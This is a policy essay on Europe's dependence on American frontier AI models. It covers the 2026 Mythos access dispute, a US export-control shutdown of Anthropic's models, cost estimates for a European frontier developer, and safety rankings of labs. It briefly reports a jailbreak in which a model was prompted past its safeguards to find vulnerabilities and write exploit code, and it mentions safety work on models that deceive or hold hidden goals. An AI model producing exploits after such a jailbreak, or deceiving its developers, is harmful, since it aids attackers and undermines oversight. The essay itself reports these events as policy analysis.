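There is little evidence that businesses need frontier AI. In November von der Leyen said that 37% of EU businesses used AI in 2025, and 66% of businesses in Finland, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. The Apply AI Strategy's figure was 13.5%, so the two probably come from different surveys or count different things. Neither shows how many firms would suffer if they had to switch from a frontier model to one a few months older, and a company that uses AI to translate its emails would hardly notice the change.

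The case is much stronger in cybersecurity. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, completed expert-level cybersecurity tasks more than 70% of the time, according to CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026). Defenders with such a model can find flaws in their own software before attackers do. In its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the European Commission expects open models to keep catching up, which will give criminals similar abilities. A bank or power company with early access to frontier models therefore has a head start of some months to repair its systems, while one without access may first learn of a flaw when it is attacked.

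Europe's dependence on foreign suppliers is harder to dispute, since every frontier model since 2023 has been American by Epoch AI's count. Between 70 and 80% of Europeans use American models, according to The National's *'Don't be a spectator'* (2026), though the figure presumably covers only people who use AI. Europe does have more than one American supplier, which protects it if one refuses to sell but not if the US government stops them all. For example, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, obtained OpenAI's most advanced models before it obtained Anthropic's, according to Boursorama's *L'UE peut enfin accéder à Mythos*.

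### The wait for Mythos

Europe's first dispute over access was with a company, Anthropic, which considered its Mythos Preview model too dangerous for general release because it was so good at breaking into software. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to a small group of mainly American organisations so that they could find and fix flaws. According to The Next Web, Mythos found vulnerabilities in systems that European banks and governments use, but no European institution could see the findings. Euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several governments demanded access. Paul Timmers, a former Commission official, warned in The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that giving such models only to selected users creates a bottleneck that could affect Europe's technological sovereignty.

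Anthropic may not have been free to share the model. TechRadar's *EU to talk with Anthropic over access to Mythos AI Model* reports that US officials had blocked wider distribution because of security risks. Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reports that Commission officials were due in San Francisco on 28 May to ask for the model in person. Competition helped Europe a little, since OpenAI offered the Commission access to its own new model while Anthropic was under pressure. According to IAPP, the offer came through George Osborne, the former British finance minister who led OpenAI's talks.

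Around the end of May, Anthropic offered ENISA access to its Mythos model. The two sides still had to agree on terms and a secure way for the agency to use the model, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. US export controls then complicated the talks. On 1 July, the Commission confirmed that the offer had not yet led to access, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

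ENISA finally received Mythos 5, the successor to the preview, in September. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute did not get it either, although the institute had been among the first foreign bodies to test the original. Britain is outside the EU and has some of the world's best model testers, so hostility to EU regulation cannot be the whole explanation.

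### The shutdown of June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it for defensive work.

Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way to get round a model's safeguards. They prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of their report and, at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, directed Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign staff. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*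 (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer that evening. Its other models stayed available.

Kahn (2026) reported the same night that the Commerce Department had used national security export controls. The exact legal basis was unclear. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought it was probably the regulations that the United States uses to restrict AI chip sales to China, according to Al Jazeera's *أنثروبيك تهز أوروبا.. هل بدأت حرب السيادة على الذكاء الاصطناعي؟*, which draws on reporting by The Economist. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the order as, by several accounts, the first export control on particular AI models rather than on hardware.

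Anthropic disputed the danger. When it tested other models, several less capable ones, including China's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. It still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic says this blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests.

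The government restored access in stages, and the two models did not return together.

| Period in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | The general public | A few Glasswing partners |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | No customers | US organisations that the government had approved |
| From 1 July | The general public | Approved US organisations |
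| From September | The general public | Selected organisations, including ENISA |

The US lifted the controls on 30 June, on terms that European governments took no part in setting. Anthropic had to look for and fix security risks, coordinate with the US government on safety standards and release procedures for current and future models, and report malicious activity at once, according to IO+'s *US lifts ban on Anthropic AI models in Europe* (2026). Anthropic also promised American officials earlier access to its most capable models for testing, along with staff and compute for joint research. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

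### How Europeans reacted

The Commission's first response was restrained. It warned that the controls should not discriminate against partners, according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). Its spokesman Thomas Regnier called the problem a "shared challenge" but said it showed why Europe needed more technological sovereignty.

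Politicians were blunter. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, wrote that a nation that depends on others for its technology can be disconnected overnight. Geert Wilders, who leads the Dutch far right, wanted access to Fable 5 restored and a faster Dutch effort to build models. Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic* reports both reactions, along with a complaint from the British MP Al Carns that British hospitals had been piloting the model. The hospitals would have had to start within three days of its release, which leaves some doubt about that claim and about IO+'s account of severe disruption at European laboratories that had built the two models into their research. Some of these users may have been thinking of Anthropic's older models, to which they never lost access.

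Researchers agreed that the shutdown was a warning but disagreed about how to respond, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to develop and run its own capable models. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for a joint investment like the one in Airbus, the aircraft maker that European governments built up together. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with models like Fable 5. He proposed securing access to American models through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats.

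The Commission responded in its Action Plan of 7 July, which says Europe risks remaining a user of foreign systems "that others can suddenly switch off". The Commission promised a blueprint by the end of 2026 with criteria for giving European organisations access to models with advanced cyber capabilities. The blueprint should also set out what the EU will do if a company or a foreign government withdraws that access. Officials will also look into buying access jointly with member states.

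These are sensible preparations, but they would not have changed much in June. The blueprint will be guidance that places no new obligations on developers, and the EU cannot make the US government follow it. The contingency measures cover only cybersecurity, whereas the Commission's warning is about the whole economy.

### What the shutdown proves

The third premise is true at least in that the US government can withdraw access. It took the most capable public model away from every user in Europe within hours and without notice. Contracts with Anthropic did not protect European companies.

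The shutdown is much weaker evidence that the United States would use this power against Europe. In August the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, warned of a "kill switch", meaning the power to cut off access to coerce or punish. Nothing in the published record suggests that the US government was trying to coerce Europe in June. Its conditions concerned Anthropic's safeguards and cooperation with American officials, and Americans lost the models too. The focus on foreigners may simply reflect the law the government chose, since export controls cover transfers to foreign nationals but not ordinary sales to Americans.

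Americans may not share the loss next time. They lost access only because Anthropic had no way to check nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need such checks. A developer that has them could obey a similar order by cutting off only foreigners, and the government would then face less pressure at home to lift the order. Mythos 5 is an early example of unequal access, because American organisations got it back more than two months before ENISA first received it.

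A lasting ban on foreigners would still be awkward to run. Al Jazeera cites Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who pointed out that American AI companies employ many foreigners, and Cynthia Kaiser, formerly of the FBI's cyber division, who noted that hackers can buy American identities on the black market. Kaiser's point suggests that a nationality rule would harm law-abiding European companies more than the criminals it was meant to stop.

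Older models limited the damage. The cost of a cut-off is roughly

days without the model × (daily value of the lost model − daily value of the best one still available).

The harm from losing access to a model depends on how long the loss lasts and how much better the model is than the remaining alternatives. In the June withdrawal, Europeans lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days but could still use models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The harm was probably small for most people, who had had the new model for only three days. It would be larger for a company that had handed whole jobs to a frontier model, and larger still if an order covered every recent American model at once.

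It is hard to say whether Europe should have wanted the US government to act differently. The stated worry was that users could get round the safeguards on a model with dangerous hacking abilities. If that was true, the order also protected Europeans, since attackers could have used the model against targets in any country. But the order also cut off Europe's access, and a European model would not remove this conflict between safety and supply. If someone found a serious jailbreak in it, European authorities would have to decide whether to withdraw it from their own hospitals and companies. The AI Act already lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model with systemic risk. Europe therefore accepts that a government may remove an unsafe model from the market, and its complaint is about who decides and by what procedure.

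A better procedure would meet part of that complaint. Anthropic itself supports a government power to block unsafe releases, if it follows a transparent legal process and has technical grounds. It has proposed scoring each jailbreak on four criteria: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first, since weaker models could do the same things. An agreed scale might have prevented the June order, or at least made the reasons for it clearer. Anthropic's named partners in this work (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) are all American, so Europe would need to join early to have much say.

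When the US government partly cleared Mythos 5, a Commerce Department spokesman spoke of both security and keeping America "the global leader in AI", according to Fortune (2026). A government with both aims may keep a restriction longer than safety requires, and outsiders will find it hard to tell when it does.

### Mutual dependence

Taken literally, the fourth premise would rule out much ordinary trade, including America's reliance on ASML's chipmaking machines. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) offers a more realistic aim for Europe, Japan and South Korea: enough capacity, choice and bargaining power to stop dependence from becoming subordination. On that view, a dependence is dangerous when one outsider can cut off the supply quickly and at little loss to itself, and the user has no adequate replacement ready.

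One objection to the case for European models is that cutting Europe off would also hurt the United States. Europe could withhold ASML's machines in response, or make it harder for American companies to sell in the single market, one of the largest in the world. American developers also want European customers, and Anthropic began working to restore access as soon as it had switched the models off.

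Threatening to withhold ASML's machines would give Europe limited leverage. An American order can cut off a model in an evening, but if ASML stopped deliveries, chipmakers could keep using the machines they already have. An embargo would also hurt chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea, whose goodwill Europe needs. The Brookings analysis warns that using such strengths as pressure would invite a confrontation in which the United States could attach conditions to advanced chips and cloud contracts. American export rules already cover some chipmaking equipment made abroad with American technology. Dada adds in *How Europe must respond to America's AI warning shot* that new technology can make any single source of leverage redundant. She recommends that middle powers bargain together, using South Korea's memory chips and Japan's chipmaking equipment as leverage alongside ASML.

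The single market is probably the better deterrent, since American companies would lose European revenue. But it deters companies more than governments. Anthropic objected to the June order but still obeyed it. There is no sign that fear of European retaliation shortened the order, though the order was a weak test of this deterrent because it was brief and barely aimed at Europe.

European models may still depend on American chips, but defenders of the argument can reply that a chip embargo would take effect more slowly than a loss of access to American models. A European developer could keep running its existing models during an embargo, which would give Europe time to negotiate. A user who reaches an American model over the internet could be cut off immediately.

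### How much a short cut-off matters

Critics can fairly say that 19 days without a new model is a weak reason for a programme that might cost hundreds of billions. Europe has put up with longer interruptions in the supply of other goods, and this one ended once the company improved its safeguards.

For Mythos 5 the interruption was longer. ENISA waited more than three months after Anthropic's first offer, and the formal controls account for less than three weeks of that. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the US government on which foreign partners could have the model. Such delays are likely to be more common than shutdowns, and they matter most in cybersecurity, where the value of a model lies in having it before attackers do.

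A single short episode is little evidence of how often cut-offs will happen or how long they will last, but it shows that they can come without warning. Every hospital and power company therefore has good reason to keep a second model ready. The Brookings analysis recommends open-weight models for this purpose. Such a fallback costs little and would have covered most of what Europeans lost in June.

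It would not give ENISA the newest cyber model. For that, Europe needs either its own frontier developer or a firmer promise from a foreign one. Dada proposes that European governments make the continent attractive for American data centres in return for such promises, and Röttger's proposal is close to this. Because a national security order overrides a company's contracts, the US government itself would have to make the promise. It would surely insist on an exception for unsafe models, and it cited a safety problem in June.

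## Whether Europe could reach the frontier, and what falling short is worth

If Europe had its own frontier model, it would not have to rely on an American promise that has exceptions. Few people have tried to estimate what such a model would cost. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), written just after the June shutdown, estimates about $500 billion over four years.

Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, envisions a coalition of the EU, Canada and Australia, which Britain, Japan and South Korea could join later. The coalition would set up a single developer that would run like a private company and absorb teams from Mistral and Cohere, but governments would pay most of the bill. The developer would need about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips and 5–6 gigawatts of power. If all went well, it could release a frontier model about two years after launch.

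| Item | Cost in billions of dollars | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and secure data centres | 275–300 | 3 million chips, with a premium for inexperience |
| Political payments | 80 | No detailed calculation |
| Staff | 65 | 7 founders, 150 senior researchers, 3,000 others |
| Compute until the new sites open | 25 | Rented clusters and public supercomputers |
| Buying existing companies | 25 | About half the sector, near current valuations |
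| Grid and power plants | 10 | Rough allowance |
| Energy | 3 | Rough allowance |
| Foreign AI agents | 3 | First 18 months |

The items add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion. Leicht calls them guesses and defends only the order of magnitude. More than half of the total comes from assuming that the project needs about as much compute as a major American developer has already scheduled. He reasons that the project would have few customers to serve at first but might need more chips for research.

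Two of the smaller figures look wrong. He budgets $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, but at $5–8 million a year each, they would cost at most $4.8 billion over four years. His $3 billion for energy is probably too low. Sites drawing 5.5 gigawatts use about 48 million megawatt-hours a year, so at $60 per megawatt-hour the money would last about a year at full power. Correcting both figures would hardly change the total. The $80 billion for political payments is a much bigger uncertainty. It would cover electricity subsidies, money for regions that host data centres and compensation for people who lose out, to keep voters and governments from abandoning the project.

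*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026) puts the cost of a serious attempt higher, at about €800 billion for the first three years, according to Nič's *Evropa a špičková AI* (2026). The economist Monika Schnitzer convened the plan, and Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center edited it. Leicht's $500 billion is about €435 billion, so the strategy's yearly cost is roughly two and a half times his.

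Europe has committed a small fraction of either sum. The seven gigafactories would get at most €10 billion of public money, about 2% of Leicht's total. At full size they would hold the equivalent of at least 600,000 H100s. Leicht's 3 million Blackwell chips would equal about 7 million H100s, because each does a little over twice the work of an H100.

The EU's best-known AI funding figure is the €200 billion that von der Leyen announced in February 2025. According to Warso (2026), in *Private Investors are Steering Europe's AI Race*, €50 billion of this comes from largely existing programmes, and private investors conditionally pledged the other €150 billion over five years. Even if all of it arrived, it would be less than half of Leicht's total, and only some would go to training frontier models. American technology companies spent over $400 billion in 2025 alone, largely on AI infrastructure,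 according to Semafor's *Europe at risk of AI-driven irrelevance*.

European governments could still raise the money. Leicht compares the sum to special debt packages that Germany has taken on alone. The coalition would also own a company whose shares it could later sell. He does not expect the governments to do it, and for now he would prefer that they negotiate access to American models.

### Obstacles that money does not remove

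Meta's experience is a good reason to doubt that money would be enough. Grimm notes in *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe* that Meta was spending $125 billion on chips in 2026 and offering some researchers over $100 million, and was still failing to catch up in June. Leicht's whole project would cost $125 billion a year. The comparison is a little unfair to Europe, because Meta needs many of its chips to serve billions of users. But Meta also started with experienced researchers and working data centres, and it does not have to hold a coalition of governments together. Europe's own record is also discouraging. France and Germany set out to build a rival to Google in 2005, but they fell out over it and split the work into two projects, which had both ended by 2013.

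The project would also depend on American chips. A US government that restricts foreign access to frontier models would have an obvious reason to restrict the chips needed to build a rival model. Leicht proposes threatening to withhold ASML's machines, raw materials and, if East Asian countries join, memory chips. Nvidia cannot make its products without these, so he hopes it would lobby Washington to allow sales to continue. He admits that this is very risky, since the coalition would be using the same leverage that it could use to bargain for access to models. Even without an export ban, the chips might arrive late. Dada notes that supply is so tight that American buyers with confirmed orders come first.

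Researchers are also hard to recruit. Leading laboratories keep many of their training methods secret, and the methods spread mainly when people change jobs, so a new developer has to hire people who have already built frontier models. Leicht budgets for matching their American pay in cash, because a European project cannot offer shares that are likely to rise sharply. But the laboratories increasingly divide up their work so that each employee knows less of it, which makes each hire less useful. Leicht also thinks the best researchers follow leaders whose judgement they trust, and that Mistral and Cohere have fallen too far behind to attract them.

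The newest obstacle is access to coding agents, AI systems that write software and run experiments with little supervision. They already do much of the work at leading developers. According to Leicht, Anthropic has limited the use of its most advanced models for developing other frontier models, and its competitors may do the same. A newcomer would then have to work with weaker agents than the leading developers use. Leicht's $3 billion for renting foreign agents helps only if a company is willing to rent them out. If agents speed up research enough, the leaders would extend their lead even over a rival with equal staff and chips.

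So far there is little public sign of this. Chinese developers have had to work around American limits on advanced chips, yet their best models have stayed within months of the frontier. The gap has neither closed nor widened dramatically over the past year. But this comparison covers only published models, so it would not show a lead that American developers had built up internally.

### What a model some months behind is worth

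A cheaper goal is to become a fast follower, a developer that stays some months behind the frontier by design or necessity. Leicht argues that this is a poor investment whether or not Europe can buy American frontier models. If the United States withholds them and they are decisive for security and the economy, a model months behind cannot replace them. If they remain for sale, Europeans would do better to import them than to pay to build weaker ones.

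The first half of this dilemma depends on how long the gap is and on what people use the models for. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by checking when a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score on a common index. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's gap was 64 days when its weights came out in November. The gap grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so comparisons made on launch day show it at its smallest.

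The gap is longer in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months in October 2026. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), gave four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared models across 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot easily train for.

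All these figures come from a period when anyone could pay to use most frontier models. This access helps followers because they can train their own models on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, learned partly from Anthropic's models, though he attributes most of its ability to other causes. If the United States withheld its best models, followers would lose those answers and know less about what they were trying to match, so the gap would probably grow when Europe most needed it to be small.

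In cybersecurity, Leicht is largely right, because defenders need a model before attackers have it. An open-weight model gives defenders no lead, because attackers can download it too. Barczentewicz, in *EU's AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2*, expects a lead of a few months to be as decisive in military work, intelligence and financial trading as in cybersecurity.

For much other work, a model that is a few months old is good enough. Barczentewicz uses small open models in his own legal research system and keeps frontier models for programming and checking the results. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will spread in repetitive automation. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks already do not justify paying for Claude Fable 5.2. Few hospitals would have to stop work if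 they lost every closed model tomorrow, because they could still use Kimi K3.1 Pro, which on Raschka's index is about level with the frontier at the beginning of September.

They would need somewhere to run it, though. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Kimi K3 takes up about 1.5 terabytes and needs a machine with at least eight of Nvidia's newest chips, or several such machines for heavy use. The best open model that fits on a single server lags the frontier by more than four months. European data centres would therefore be useful in a crisis even if nobody had trained a frontier model in them.

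The second half of the dilemma, that Europeans should import whatever is for sale, leaves out how quickly access can change. The US government withdrew a model in an evening, while a capable developer takes years to build, so Europe cannot wait to find out whether it will be cut off. Air Street Press' *Europe cannot rent its way to AI sovereignty*, by an investor in AI companies, makes this case well. A credible European model would let Europe survive a cut-off and bargain with an alternative in hand.

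But Europe already has an alternative that others paid for. In a cut-off, the benefit of a European follower is roughly

chance of a cut-off × days it lasts × (daily value of the European model − daily value of the best open model available).

The follower is worth funding only if that benefit plus any gain in bargaining power exceeds its cost. For general work the expression in brackets is now close to zero or negative, since Mistral Large 4 trails several Chinese open models. It could be positive for a defence ministry that refuses to use Chinese models, or for everyone if developers elsewhere stopped publishing weights. Nič reports that China is considering restrictions on its own models. Amazon's open model Ergo makes Europe less dependent on Chinese developers, and according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Enters the Open Model Race With Ergo*, it costs a tenth as much as the closed models it trails.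 But Amazon may not publish a successor.

Leicht accepts that a follower has some lesser benefits, since it puts pressure on American prices and lets companies retrain a model on data they would not send abroad. He would encourage European followers through ordinary economic policy rather than a large joint project. This position is reasonable and fits Mistral, which private investors already finance.

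### Guaranteed access first

*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* considers both building a European frontier model and securing foreign ones, but concentrates on securing foreign models because building one would cost so much. The strategy's senior council includes the Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion. According to Nič, the group thinks a half-hearted attempt to build a frontier model would probably be the worst option.

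It proposes to trade compute for access. American developers are short of sites where they can build data centres quickly. France, Scandinavia and the Iberian peninsula have cheap electricity, and Germany and Poland have old industrial sites with large grid connections. A host country would offer a site and a fast permit. In return, the developer would sign a contract giving the host the same access as the developer's domestic customers, including to restricted programmes such as Glasswing. A developer that broke the contract would lose its favourable electricity supply and, in the extreme case, its chips, which the host would redirect to other uses.

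The plan calls for €100 billion of public money and aims to attract €1.5 trillion from private investors, to raise Europe's share of the world's compute from 5% to 15% by 2030, according to Tech.eu's *Europe at "acute risk of marginalisation" unless billions in AI funding committed* (2026). Taxpayers would provide only a small share of the total. That total is larger than either estimate for a frontier project, but private investors would expect to earn most of it back by selling computing power.

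This strategy's great advantage is that it could give Europeans the newest models, which no fallback can do. Among the strategies Europe could start now, it is the only one that might have got ENISA the latest version of Mythos. Barczentewicz adds that if American companies also served their American customers from European data centres, cutting Europe off would hurt those customers directly. The US government would probably care more about that harm than about a developer's lost sales abroad.

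The weak point is enforcement, because an order from Washington would override the developer's contract. If Europe took over the chips, it would gain computing power but not the model's weights. The threat of a takeover could also put investors off. Grimm reports that American companies already hesitate to build their largest data centres in Europe, because they fear new copyright rules, fines and taxes once they have spent the money. A clause that lets governments redirect the companies' chips would add to those fears.

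Europe would also have to stay united in a dispute, and Grimm doubts that it would, since eastern members need American troops to deter Russia. Frederike, in *Europe 2031 is a bet, not a forecast*, criticises a similar proposal for deepening Europe's dependence on three American cloud companies in return for guarantees that might not hold. These objections are serious, but most concern how much a guarantee is worth, and they do not make a European frontier model any cheaper. The Commission is already relying on negotiated access for cybersecurity, as Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*.

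### Cheaper strategies

The economist Luis Garicano and his co-author Saa-Requejo argue in *The smart second mover* that Europe should give up the race to build models and try to profit from using them. They compare Europe to 19th-century America and Germany, which grew rich by applying technology that Britain had developed first. If several companies sell similar models, competition will push prices down, and most of the profit will go to businesses that use AI in ways others cannot easily copy. Spotify and SAP, for example, became global companies by building on American-owned platforms.

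Garicano and Saa-Requejo want EU law to keep that competition alive. Developers would have to offer standard interfaces, let customers take their training data to a rival and refrain from exclusive deals. The EU did something similar when it forced banks to open their systems to other financial companies. They also propose that European manufacturers and hospitals pool data, and that companies get tax breaks for adopting AI. They want to drop some of the AI Act's rules for uses such as health care and rely more on checks after a product is on sale, which would mean finding some failures only after they had harmed patients.

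Bruegel's *Catch-up with the US or prosper below the tech frontier?* (2024) had reached a similar conclusion, pointing out that even a well-equipped European developer would lack the large software and advertising businesses through which American companies earn back their training costs. Since then the market has moved partly in the direction that Garicano and Saa-Requejo expected. In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, had open weights, according to Tom's Hardware. But closed developers took 96% of the model revenue there between May and September 2025, so customers were willing to pay much more for the best models.

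Easy switching between suppliers would help much less if the US government blocked all the American ones at once. Ward-Jackson and McBride propose "AI latency" for that situation in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy* (Lawfare, 2026). Europe would keep the ability to produce a good enough model in a crisis. The idea comes from countries such as Japan, which has no nuclear weapons but has the materials and skills to make them fairly quickly.

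A group of willing countries would start with a permanent laboratory that distils and adapts the best open models, as Singapore does for South-East Asian languages. They would invest in shared data and computers, and train people in every stage of building a model. Their governments would buy some open-source AI and practise switching suppliers. They would also agree in advance on what counts as a crisis, such as sudden export restrictions, to avoid losing weeks arguing about it.

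Adapting open models is the best value of the fallback plans, because the staff and computers it requires would be useful in normal times too. But an adapted model will usually remain about as far behind the frontier as the original, and in a long dispute Europe might get neither new open models nor the chips to train a large one of its own.

A new technical approach that needed far less compute would reduce both the cost and the dependence on American chips. SPRIND's €125 million competition for such ideas costs about 0.03% of Leicht's total, so even a small chance of success could justify it. Leicht accepts such bets as part of a wider portfolio but calls them long shots. His examples are AMI, the company of the French researcher Yann LeCun, and LawZero, a Canadian non-profit that also designs its systems around safety. He thinks that if a better method exists, a frontier developer with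 more chips and researchers will probably find it. Even if Europeans found it first, such a developer could copy it and run it at a larger scale.

### The cost of having to buy European

A European developer needs customers, and governments could provide them by obliging Europeans to buy its models. Leicht expects his project might need this kind of protection to get started. He also warns that such protection would be disastrous if the model were second-rate, because companies outside Europe would be using a better one.

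The price of a model is a poor guide to this cost. In July 2026, an average task in Artificial Analysis' tests cost $0.04 with DeepSeek's best model, $0.95 with Kimi K3 and $2.75 with Fable, according to Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*. Suppose an engineer costs her employer $60 an hour, and a weaker model's work takes her ten minutes longer to check. The extra checking adds $10 to each task, more than three times the price of using Fable. The cheap model would be the better buy for sorting invoices, where nobody checks each result.

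In competitive work the loss can be greater. Grimm notes that a slightly better legal argument or trading decision may win everything, so a European firm with a nearly equal model could still lose the contract. Weaker models may also leave more security flaws in the software they write. The firm would face these disadvantages every day, whereas a protected supplier would help it only during a cut-off.

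The ownership rules in the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would apply to public buyers, not private firms. Barczentewicz thinks the Act would still do harm in defence and intelligence, where Europe most needs the best models. The draft's exception for providers from approved countries does not apply at the highest level. The exception also excludes countries that obstruct the supply of advanced technology, which, read literally, would rule out any country with export controls, including the United States. Authorities could also buy from outside if they had no adequate alternative, but they might first have to hold a tender and show that it had failed.

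Governments could reasonably give European AI some preference when they buy. Air Street Press wants them to be demanding early customers for it, and an authority that translates letters or sorts applications would lose little by buying a slightly older model. In cyber defence, the same rule would give up the months of warning that make a frontier model valuable. For that work, governments could instead require each buyer to keep a second model installed and practise switching to it, as Ward-Jackson and McBride suggest for public services. The buyer could then use the best model available until it lost access.

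## How safety work at European developers compares with that at the leading laboratories

A hospital or ministry that replaces an American model with a European one also comes to rely on a different developer's safety practices. Mistral, the leading European developer, publishes much less about its safety work than Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. (Google DeepMind is based in London, but its American parent company controls it.) In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rated nine companies on safety and ranked Mistral last. The ranking should be treated with some caution because it depends heavily on what companies choose to publish.

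### What safety work consists of

Outsiders can compare six kinds of safety work, though some much better than others. The main examples below come from the Index's evidence, which ends on 3 June 2026. All three leading companies have released newer models since.

Tests for dangerous capabilities check whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer systems, and whether it could deceive its developers or automate AI research. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts try to get its help with known weapons. They found the model good at combining published knowledge but weak where a task called for a new approach, and too confident that its plans would work. Some tests used a version without the usual refusals, because refusals can hide what a model is able to do. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.7 needed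 strong safeguards, but acknowledged that it is hard to be confident whether a model has crossed the threshold for producing known weapons.

A safety framework is a developer's published rules for testing its models for severe risks and responding to any it finds. Google DeepMind's framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards, and lower alert thresholds that give early warning. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level.

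Alignment research is work on making models do what their developers intend. Interpretability research is the study of what a model is computing, based on the activity inside its network. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and turned to partial methods that already help with safety, such as uncovering a model's hidden goal. OpenAI applies some alignment research internally. It uses a second model to read everything its internal coding agents write and do, including their reasoning, and to alert staff to actions that may go against a user's intentions or company rules.

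Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave it to outside testers from the British and American governments and from specialist companies such as Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Some testers received a version that refused fewer requests. But OpenAI controls what they can publish about the period before release, and its own staff had already been using the model widely for some time when the testers finished.

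Incident reports let governments and other developers learn what has gone wrong. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used the company's coding tool to attack about thirty targets, and had succeeded in a few cases. Security specialists welcomed the report, but some complained that it left out the technical details they needed to check it.

Developers also protect their models' weights from theft. Google DeepMind bases its protection on RAND's scale of security levels. Outsiders can rarely tell how well any company meets such a standard, and the Future of Life Institute did not try to grade companies on this.

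### Mistral's place in the Index

The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. They used company documents, research papers, press reports and independent test results, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered the survey, but Mistral, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not.

Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the domains they knew best, and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the grades to numbers, from 4 for an A to 0 for an F, and averaged them.

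| Company | Overall score | Safety papers, 2023 to May 2026 | Harmful requests refused in AIR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 46 | 86% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 28 | 93% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 40 | 77% |
| Meta | 1.32 | 9 | No result |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0 | 94% |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 4 | 86% |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0 | 77% |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0 | 78% |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0 | 40% |

The counts of papers include only research relevant to extreme risks, so a company with a zero may still have published other safety research. The last column comes from a Stanford test with 5,694 prompts covering 314 categories of risk.

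Mistral failed five of the six domains. The evidence concerned Mistral Large 3, the predecessor of the model it launched in October.

| Domain | Mistral's grade | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | No published tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing or rewards for people who report flaws |
| Current harms | F | Poor results in independent safety tests |
| Safety frameworks | F | No published framework |
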